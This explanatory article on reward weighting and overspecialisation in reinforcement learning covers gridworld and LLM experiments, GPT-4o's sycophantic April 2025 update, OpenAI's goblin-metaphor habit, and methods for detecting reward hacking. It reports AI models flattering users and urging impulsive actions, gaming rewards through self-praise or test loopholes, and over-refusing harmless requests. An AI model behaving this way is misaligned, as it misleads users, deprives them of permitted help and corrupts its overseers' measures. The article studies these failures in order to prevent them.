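In the separate sweep by Weights & Biases, which used the same task with spawners, moderate penalties made a pattern-removing agent both less safe and less effective. Its performance dropped quickly once the penalty exceeded about 0.35, whereas Wainwright and Eckersley's agent still completed 70% of the task at 0.5. A safe weight in one set-up may therefore be too high in another. When the task was to create patterns, agents at every penalty in the sweep had a negative combined score for task, speed and side effects, so an agent that did nothing would have done better.

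### Weights that suit only one set-up

Most designers find their weights by trial and error, and the weights they choose may suit only the algorithm and settings they used. Booth and colleagues tested this in their gridworld with food and water. At each step the agent is either hungry or fed, and either thirsty or not. The reward assigns each of the four combinations a number of points, which acts as a weight. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training.

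They then changed one setting at a time and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for learning rates (which set the size of each update) of 0.25 and 0.05. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the highest agreement between any two was 0.25.

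One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and took away 1 point otherwise. During training, agents spent an average of 87,000 to 102,000 time steps fed with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. These ranges come from 1,000 repeated runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The low agreement does not mean that most rewards led to bad behaviour. A different discount factor can change the best policy, as in Humphrys's example, and the ranking measures fast learning as well as good final behaviour. The experiment also covers only one small world. Even so, designers who change the algorithm or its settings have reason to check for overspecialisation again, even if they keep the same weights.

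Booth and colleagues' study of 30 experts found a similar problem with hand-tuned rewards. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One had discarded a reward that kept agents fed for about 138,000 time steps under the algorithm DDQN, in favour of one that kept them fed for about 1,000. The researchers retrained agents on all the rewards with standard settings rather than the experts' own, so this shows that the chosen rewards transferred badly. They may still have been the best choice in each expert's own set-up.

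The right reward values also depend on the environment. One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being just one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. With food and water in adjacent corners, the best policy is to go back and forth between them, as intended. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy is to stay by the water and remain hungry, because the agent would lose more points on the long walks than it would gain by eating. In the easy layouts, 83% of the experts' rewards worked, so most of the faulty rewards mentioned earlier failed only in harder layouts.

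Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to how experts chose their numbers. In 83% of the sessions, the expert rated how good each state was on its own, without working out how the points would add up over time.

### Equal weights against emphasis in language models

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared equal and unequal weights directly. They trained language models to turn a written description of a business process, such as handling an order, into a diagram in a standard notation called BPMN. The reward had three terms, each scored from 0 to 1:

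- Syntax is the average of 16 checks of the notation's rules, for instance that every split in the flow has a matching join.
- Readability is the average of 15 measures of complexity, most of which favour small and simple diagrams. The paper calls it pragmatic quality.
- Fidelity is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram. The paper calls it semantic quality.

The equal-weight reward gave each of the three terms a third of the weight. Three other rewards each gave one term three fifths of the weight and the other two terms a fifth each. An output that the software could not convert into a usable diagram scored −1 in total.

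The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. In the main comparison, both first learned to imitate example diagrams through supervised fine-tuning. They then went through reinforcement learning for one pass over the same 1,552 examples, using Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like GRPO, GSPO normalises rewards within each group, but it bases its updates on the probability of the whole response. Each group contained four diagrams. For the test, every model drew one diagram for each of 105 new descriptions.

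| Model | Training | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fine-tuning only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama | Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama | Emphasis on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama | Emphasis on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama | Emphasis on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
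| Qwen | Equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen | Emphasis on syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen | Emphasis on readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen | Emphasis on fidelity | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

Increasing the weight of a reward term lowered Llama's score on that term every time. The worst case was syntax, where the score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 and the number of valid outputs fell from 102 to 82. The model's diagrams then had similarly low syntax scores whatever the description.

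Qwen's results were milder and more varied. Emphasising readability raised readability, raised fidelity slightly and lowered syntax by 0.076, which is an ordinary trade-off. Emphasising syntax left syntax almost unchanged. Emphasising fidelity lowered fidelity slightly and gave the highest readability of the three emphasised runs. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability is the easiest term to improve because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. Similarly, in the GDPO sweep, an easy length limit dominated at almost any weight.

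The paper's abstract says that emphasising a dimension "fails to improve it", but Qwen's gain in readability is an exception. The paper recommends equal weights as the default.

### Why the emphasised runs failed

An exact optimiser could not have produced most of these results. The scores in the table cover only valid outputs, so they leave out part of what the models earned. If v is the share of valid outputs, the average total reward is

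v·(weighted average of the three scores) − (1 − v)

The equal-weight Llama model has a weighted average of 0.861 when syntax counts for three fifths, and 97% of its outputs are valid. It would therefore score 0.81 on the reward that emphasises syntax, while the model trained on that reward scores 0.32. The next table gives the same comparison for all six emphasised runs, calculated from the published averages.

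| Reward | Llama, equal weights | Llama, trained on this reward | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, trained on this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on syntax | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Emphasis on readability | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Emphasis on fidelity | 0.68 | −0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In five of the six cases, the equal-weight model does better on the emphasised reward than the model trained to maximise it. These figures come from test descriptions, but a difference as large as Llama's indicates that training failed to find available policies that were better for the emphasised reward. The comparison also avoids a complication in applying the monotonicity proof. Because the three weights always add up to 1, emphasising one term also made the penalty for invalid output heavier relative to the other two, so more than one weight changed.

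Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that when a single term dominates, the comparison within each group depends on that term alone, so the signal becomes noisy if the diagrams hardly differ on it. But a term that hardly varies has little effective weight, so the other two terms would decide the update, still in equal proportion. The scores also come from fixed rules, so small differences in them are not measurement noise.

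Their other explanation is that all three qualities depend on the same diagram, so pursuing one disrupts the structure the others need. This could explain why Qwen's syntax got worse when readability was given more weight. It does not explain why Llama's syntax got worse when syntax was given more weight, since breaking a syntax rule then reduced the reward more than before.

The result of Llama's run with emphasis on fidelity is especially hard to attribute to the weights. The model seems to have learned very little in this run, since its final scores are close to those from fine-tuning alone and valid outputs rose only from 36 to 38. The run with equal weights reached 102 valid outputs, even though the incentive to produce valid diagrams was almost the same. Based on the scores after fine-tuning, a valid diagram was worth about 1.7 points more than an invalid one under either reward.

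Chance differences between runs may account for much of this. Rombach and colleagues implemented the equal-weight reward in two ways that always give the same total. When they trained Llama on each without prior fine-tuning, one run scored 0.839 on syntax with 39 valid outputs, and the other 0.664 with 88. With prior fine-tuning, the same two versions scored 0.869 and 0.926. Even this smaller difference was highly significant in the paper's statistical test, although the rewards were identical. The test compares two finished models across the test descriptions, so it can show that the models differ but not that the weights caused the difference.

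The 0.664 run also resembles the run that collapsed when syntax was emphasised. Its scores for syntax, readability and fidelity were 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, compared with 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 in the collapsed run. Llama can evidently reach much the same poor result with equal weights.

Without fine-tuning, whether emphasising a term improved its score depends on which of the two equal-weight runs is the baseline. Compared with the run that scored 0.664 on syntax, all three terms scored higher when emphasised. Compared with the other run, syntax and readability scored lower when emphasised.

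The paper describes no repeated training runs with different random seeds. It lists 48 configurations, but half of them differ from the other half only in a grammar constraint applied during generation, after training, so they appear to come from 24 training runs, one for each combination of model, starting point and reward. Llama's 0.264 drop on syntax is larger than the 0.175 gap between its identically rewarded runs, but one pair of runs is too few to establish how large such gaps can get.

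Changing the penalty for invalid output, another form of reweighting, produced the study's clearest overspecialisation. When the researchers raised the score for an invalid output from −1 to 0, the fine-tuned Llama model hardly changed. Qwen's readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.964, but its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its fidelity score from 0.567 to 0.547. The syntax scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002. Rombach and colleagues conclude that Qwen applied one simple template to every description, however complex the process.

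They suggest that the penalty had kept Qwen's diagrams varied, because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. But Qwen produced slightly more valid outputs without the penalty (104 compared with 101). The template also earned slightly less under the new reward than the model trained with the penalty would have, averaging about 0.75 compared with 0.76.

Equal weights are a sensible starting point for this task, since they worked well for both fine-tuned models. To show that weighting one reward term more heavily causes collapse, researchers would need to run each setting several times and test milder ratios than 3:1:1.

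### Harmlessness and over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Refusals rarely cause direct harm, so a reward term for harmlessness alone scores them highly even when the request was harmless. Only other terms, such as helpfulness, penalise unnecessary refusals.

Concern about over-refusal grew with the safety training of the early 2020s. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) credits methods from 2022, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, with making models much more robust against harmful requests, but notes that stronger safety optimisation can also cause exaggerated refusals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes chat models from 2023 that reacted to single words out of context. A common test was to ask how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Such refusals were discussed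 most in connection with Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 behaved similarly. They have since become less prominent, as developers gained better control over their models and built tests for over-refusal. These episodes do not isolate the effect of any one reward weight, because the companies changed many things at once.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training objective had separate terms for harmful requests, harmless requests and harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers lowered the weight on the harmful-request term from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 and kept everything else the same. Lower weights made the model more willing to answer on most over-refusal tests, but at 0.5 its scores on two safety tests fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and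 from 0.979 to 0.878.

Lowering the weight reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety. The same paper reports that another method, which acts on the directions in the training gradient linked to refusal, reduced over-refusal by a comparable amount overall while keeping safety scores of 0.95 and 0.981. Much of the over-refusal at full weight could therefore have been avoided without most of that loss in safety.

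In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) added a reward term instead. They suspected that models refuse too readily because they never think through what a harmful reading of a request would involve. On harmful requests, their reward therefore combined the safety of the final answer with a bonus, capped at 0.3, for harmful content in the reasoning before it. They rewarded helpfulness on harmless requests, which they included partly to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

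The first training run used GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and applied the combined reward to the whole response. The safety of the model's answers levelled off early, but its reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well beyond what the method needed. The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful. A reward term meant to reduce over-refusal had produced a different kind of overspecialisation.

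The cap limited the bonus a response could earn for harmful reasoning, but it did not limit the bonus's effective weight. Once the answers were about equally safe, the bonus could dominate GRPO's updates, like the small brevity term in the earlier example.

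## Cases in deployed chat models

OpenAI has traced two unwanted behaviours in ChatGPT to rewards used in training. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. From November 2025, newer models used goblins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Outsiders cannot repeat the training runs, so the evidence about causes comes mainly from OpenAI.

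### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

When OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, its staff test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and more recent data. One change added a reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

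On 2 May, OpenAI said it believed the combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures or whether anyone had lowered its weight, but adding a term dilutes the influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same.

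OpenAI had given a shorter explanation a few days earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. The later account describes the reward term based on these ratings as new. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to select training examples.

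### How harmless changes can add up

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have made the model more flattering. This can happen even if every separate test is accurate. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 points more on user ratings. If the designers add the ratings with a weight of 1, the honest reply still leads by 0.4. If they instead halve the weight of the primary signal, it leads by 0.5. If they do both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1.

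Several changes that push in the same direction can have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model flatters users in 2% of its responses, and each of three changes raises the log-odds of flattery by 1.5. Any one change raises the share to about 8%, any two to about 29%, and all three to about 65%.

A simpler possibility is that one of the changes caused most of the problem alone. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so that change could still have looked beneficial on everything the company measured. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time (ablation), and it has published no such experiment.

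Sycophancy can also grow without a reward for agreement. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rewarded a small model only for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The model still learned to follow almost every wrong hint from a user if the hints in training were right at least half the time. The thumbs ratings are therefore a plausible cause of GPT-4o's behaviour but not the only possible one.

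### Why testing missed the problem

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts. In April these covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

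OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare results from a small number of users trying the new model with results from the old one. The tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of responses and how much people used the chatbot, all of which flattery can improve. Thumbs ratings had also served as a reward in training, so the tests partly repeated the training measure with new users. An over-optimised model does well on such a test, just as it earns more of the proxy reward on prompts held back from training.

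The selection process may have added to the pressure towards flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update. The company chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and released these to some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing the version that users like best is a form of best-of-n selection, so it can favour flattery even without further training.

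OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The newspaper's sources describe a more specific warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI has a reason to play down a warning it ignored, and some of the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot assess their motives. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it. The company later called this the wrong choice.

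### The rollback and the version that replaced it

OpenAI monitored the new model over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April its behaviour was clearly falling short of the company's expectations. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

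OpenAI rolled back to the previous version, known internally as GG, which dated from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback undid the April changes but left the sycophancy that earlier training had produced. A comparison with GG therefore understates the April model's overshoot.

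The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. HH was the default model for only a few days, so these cases provide little evidence about the effect of the April reward change. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users complained that it was colder. Users evidently disagree about how much warmth is too much, which makes it hard to set a target level of warmth for the reward.

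### What remains unknown and what critics say

OpenAI did not publish the weights on its reward signals, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Without the weights or an ablation, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thumbs ratings would have been harmless at a lower weight. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer diagnosis, writing that teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the view that reweighting was the cause, but the article includes no figures and does not specify whether the staff meant the weight of a reward term or the share of such exchanges in the training data.

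In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Unlike the usual reward model, it would learn from ratings of single responses rather than comparisons between two. Lambert thinks the model was probably too easy to over-optimise, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it existed. His claim that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimises for the simplest one is too strong. With equal weights, Rombach and colleagues' Llama model improved on all three of its reward terms, although an easy term did dominate in other experiments.

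Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. He disagrees, and blames a training process that had grown in complexity faster than its tests had. People who shape model behaviour at several laboratories told him that they were not concerned with keeping users engaged. But the newspaper reported that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that HH did well on it. This suggests that engagement influenced which version the company released, but it does not show that anyone intended the model to be sycophantic.

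Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Because the designers had written down what they wanted before the update, this is a clearer case of overspecialisation than one where the target emerges only after complaints. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler argues that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback solved the problem.

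Most of OpenAI's remedies concern testing and release decisions. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more importance to hands-on testing. The last promise addresses Willison's main criticism, that OpenAI had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts' impressions. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

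OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy and would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The change to feedback is another reweighting. Long-term satisfaction may be harder to win through flattery than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy for what is good for the user.

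### The goblins

OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the goblin habit came from a reward for one of these personalities, called Nerdy.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A large relative rise can be hard to notice when a word is rare. If a word appeared in 1 of every 10,000 responses, a 175% rise would bring it to fewer than 3 in 10,000.

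The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", an average of about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

That concentration did not prove that a reward was responsible. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could have led to some mentions of goblins without any special training. To check the rewards, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2%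 of the datasets in the audit.

Higher scores for these responses correspond to the positive covariance that makes a trait grow, whether they come from the words themselves or from a playful style that often includes them. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how much extra reward responses mentioning a goblin received. Its strength as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which must be at least 21, with 16 in favour. If scores were unrelated to creature words and the datasets were independent, a share at least this high would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more.

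### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. If each prompt had its own separate policy, as in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, other prompts would have been unaffected. To check, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, this means that the log-odds rose about equally, as expected if training made the word more likely everywhere by a similar factor. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training, although the comparison alone can't exclude a second cause that affected both kinds of prompt.

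Training a model on its own responses can reinforce such a habit. When a playful style earns a high reward, some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. If developers then use the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the tic again by imitation. The fine-tuning examples don't have to include the Nerdy prompt, so the model can learn to use the tic without that personality. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

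### Repairs and the relapse in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of the goblin mentions, so retiring it could be expected to cut them by about two thirds if its former users then saw goblins no more often than other users. Retiring it could not stop the other personalities from mentioning goblins. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

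These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Removing the prompt that had triggered the reward was therefore not enough to remove what the model had learned. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the faulty reward and how much from the fine-tuning data.

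Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model from ever talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction does not change the network itself, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

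### A shifted balance and a faulty term

The two cases involve different faults. OpenAI reports that the GPT-4o update changed the relative influence of its reward terms. It regards thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says the problem arose because the update as a whole weakened the primary signal that had kept the preference for agreeable answers under control. In the goblin case, OpenAI reports no change in any weight. It says it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures, so the fault lay in what the Nerdy reward measured.

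The difference affects the choice of repair. If OpenAI had given the ratings a smaller weight or strengthened the primary signal, it might have kept the useful information in the ratings without the excessive flattery. A smaller weight on the Nerdy reward would have slowed the spread of goblin mentions but also weakened the playful style the designers wanted. Changing the scoring so that creature words did not raise the score would have addressed the fault more directly.

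The two faults overlap in practice. Thumbs ratings are also a flawed measure, because people sometimes reward agreement rather than quality, and the weight on a faulty term determines how quickly its errors spread. The goblins are a milder problem than the flattery. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and the habit became a nuisance mainly through repetition.

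### Changing rewards to suppress habits

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a more systematic attempt to link unwanted habits to rewards. Reflection's staff observed the habits while training Beam, the company's first open-weight model, rather than after release. They found that many habits were already present after supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning could make them much more or less common.

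They predicted these changes from two quantities measured at the start of reinforcement learning. The first is π, the share of responses that show the habit. The second is g, the number of standard deviations by which such responses outscore the others in their group. The habit's log-odds L then change over training time t at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2·κη·g·π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that reflects the speed of learning. A habit grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and stays about as common as before if g is close to zero.

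In the earlier formula for the exact optimum, a fixed bonus raises the log-odds of a habit by the same amount whether the habit is rare or common. Here the log-odds of a rare habit rise more slowly, because few of the sampled responses contain it. The habit's share of responses changes in proportion to the square of π(1 − π), so for the same g it grows about 640 times faster at 50% than at 1%. Reusing a model's own responses is therefore more dangerous. If fine-tuning on them raises a habit from 0.1% to 1%, the equation implies that reinforcement learning will at first spread it nearly 100 times as fast as it would have from 0.1%.

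The Reflection team fitted κη on one completed run and used the same value for other runs. A related equation predicted how much each reward component would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual reward gains. A simpler prediction, based only on the model's best score in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The team reports that the equation for habits also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes, which they applied to reduce heavily templated answers and unnecessary formatting.

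## How to detect overspecialisation

Reflection's equation predicts whether a habit will spread, but only after someone has noticed and counted it. Total reward, the most readily available measure, does not help to find problems, because training raises it whether the agent reaches the intended balance or goes far past it, as the rushed parcel robot did. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly notes that a language model's genuine and exploitative responses can both score highly, so its method examines the reward model's internal representations as well as its scores.

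A flat total reward doesn't rule out overspecialisation either. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration in finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. They also measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 episodes from each trained agent, and it was often clearly positive, even for agents that exploited the proxy. This correlation compares episodes from a single policy, so it doesn't show how the two rewards will change when training moves to another policy.

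### Log every term separately

For each response, a team can record every reward term's unweighted score, along with the prompt, the training step and the current weights. It can then plot each term's average score, its spread within groups and its correlation with the other terms.

The scores for each reward term should be unweighted, because changing a term's weight changes its weighted score even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose the weight on brevity rises from 1 to 2 and the average unweighted brevity score falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The weighted brevity score rises from 0.6 to 1.0. If correctness has a weight of 1 and its score stays at 0.7, the total rises from 1.3 to 1.7, although the model is less brief and no more correct.

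A reward term's spread should be measured across responses to the same prompt, since this spread determines the term's effective weight under GRPO. Brevity may vary widely between prompts, because some questions need longer answers, yet hardly vary among answers to the same prompt. The share of groups in which a term varies at all also helps identify terms that have saturated or that the model almost never satisfies.

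Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test case in which logging the reward terms separately makes the problem visible. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one of four irrelevant traits: particular words, a fixed format, polite closing phrases or self-praise. They tried each trait on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the judge's score fell or levelled off.

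The logged correlations also gave an early warning. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how strongly each trait correlated with task success over the first 60 steps, and on both datasets the traits with stronger correlations took hold sooner. On health questions, polite closings took hold at about step 68 and self-praise at about step 460. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the covariance formula, because the task reward itself reinforces traits that correlate with success.

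The researchers could separate the bonus from the judge's score because they had added the bonus themselves. If an ordinary judge scored self-praise higher, the effect would be part of a single score, and logging each reward term separately would not reveal it. Such logging also misses traits that no term measures.

Many teams also log the KL divergence from the reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that this figure combines all deviations without regard to their meaning. A model can go from flattering in 1% of its responses to flattering in half of them at a KL divergence of only about 1.6. Trivial changes that contribute 0.02 per token add up to 10 over a 500-token answer, so a large change in one trait can be hard to see among them.

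### Score checkpoints on measures kept out of training

A team can check for overspecialisation by scoring a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on a measure not used in the reward, such as human ratings or a separate benchmark, and plotting the scores beside the logged reward terms. If a term favoured by the reweighting keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the model may be overspecialising.

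Detecting overspecialisation depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table gives results for the models that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained to follow instructions. IFBench tests that skill, while Arena-Hard is a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge's score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
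| With bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The bonus for self-praise lowered the model's IFBench score by almost 10 points, yet that model scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured the habits these models learned. A held-out measure is therefore of little use if it shares the reward's weakness.

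The comparison also needs a control run without the reweighting. On the health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the model trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4. A team that compared the last model only with the untrained one would record an improvement and miss that it was only about a third of the control run's gain.

Held-out measures become less informative the more developers use them to make decisions. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a diagnostic measure comes under optimisation pressure once developers use it to decide when to stop training or include it in the training objective. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by their scores on one benchmark also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. A team can reduce the problem by keeping one more measure that it uses only for the final check.

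### Sweep the weight

In a weight sweep, the team trains the model at several values of one weight and keeps everything else fixed. It repeats each setting with several random seeds, which determine chance events such as the responses the model samples. It then plots each raw term and the held-out measure against the weight. It also plots the favoured term against the other terms. Each point in these plots is one run.

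A flat stretch followed by a steep one suggests a switch between policies or the rapid spread of a rare trait. If the held-out measure peaks while the favoured term keeps rising, increasing the weight beyond the peak does harm. The sweep should extend past the weight the team plans to use, to show how close that weight is to a jump or a decline.

If the tested weights are too far apart, the team can miss a good compromise, such as the parcel robot's brisk policy. The team can locate each jump by repeatedly testing the midpoint between two weights that give different behaviour, which halves the interval each time.

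Each weight needs to be tested with several seeds because even identical rewards can produce very different models, as they did in Rombach and colleagues' runs. If a certain weight makes 30% of runs collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse is 70% with one run, 34% with three and 17% with five.

Even five runs give only a rough estimate of when a problem will start. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems whose automatic checks had a loophole, and recorded the step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole. For each of eight training set-ups, they used the median step from five runs to estimate the median from five others, and the average error was 23.5%. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the runs they were trying to predict.

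Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a smaller model, and its error was 11.3%. It tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, exploit the loophole or do something else, and learns from the earlier runs how these probabilities change. This could greatly reduce the compute needed for sweeps. They varied model size, prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, but did not test whether the simulator can predict the effect of a new reward weight.

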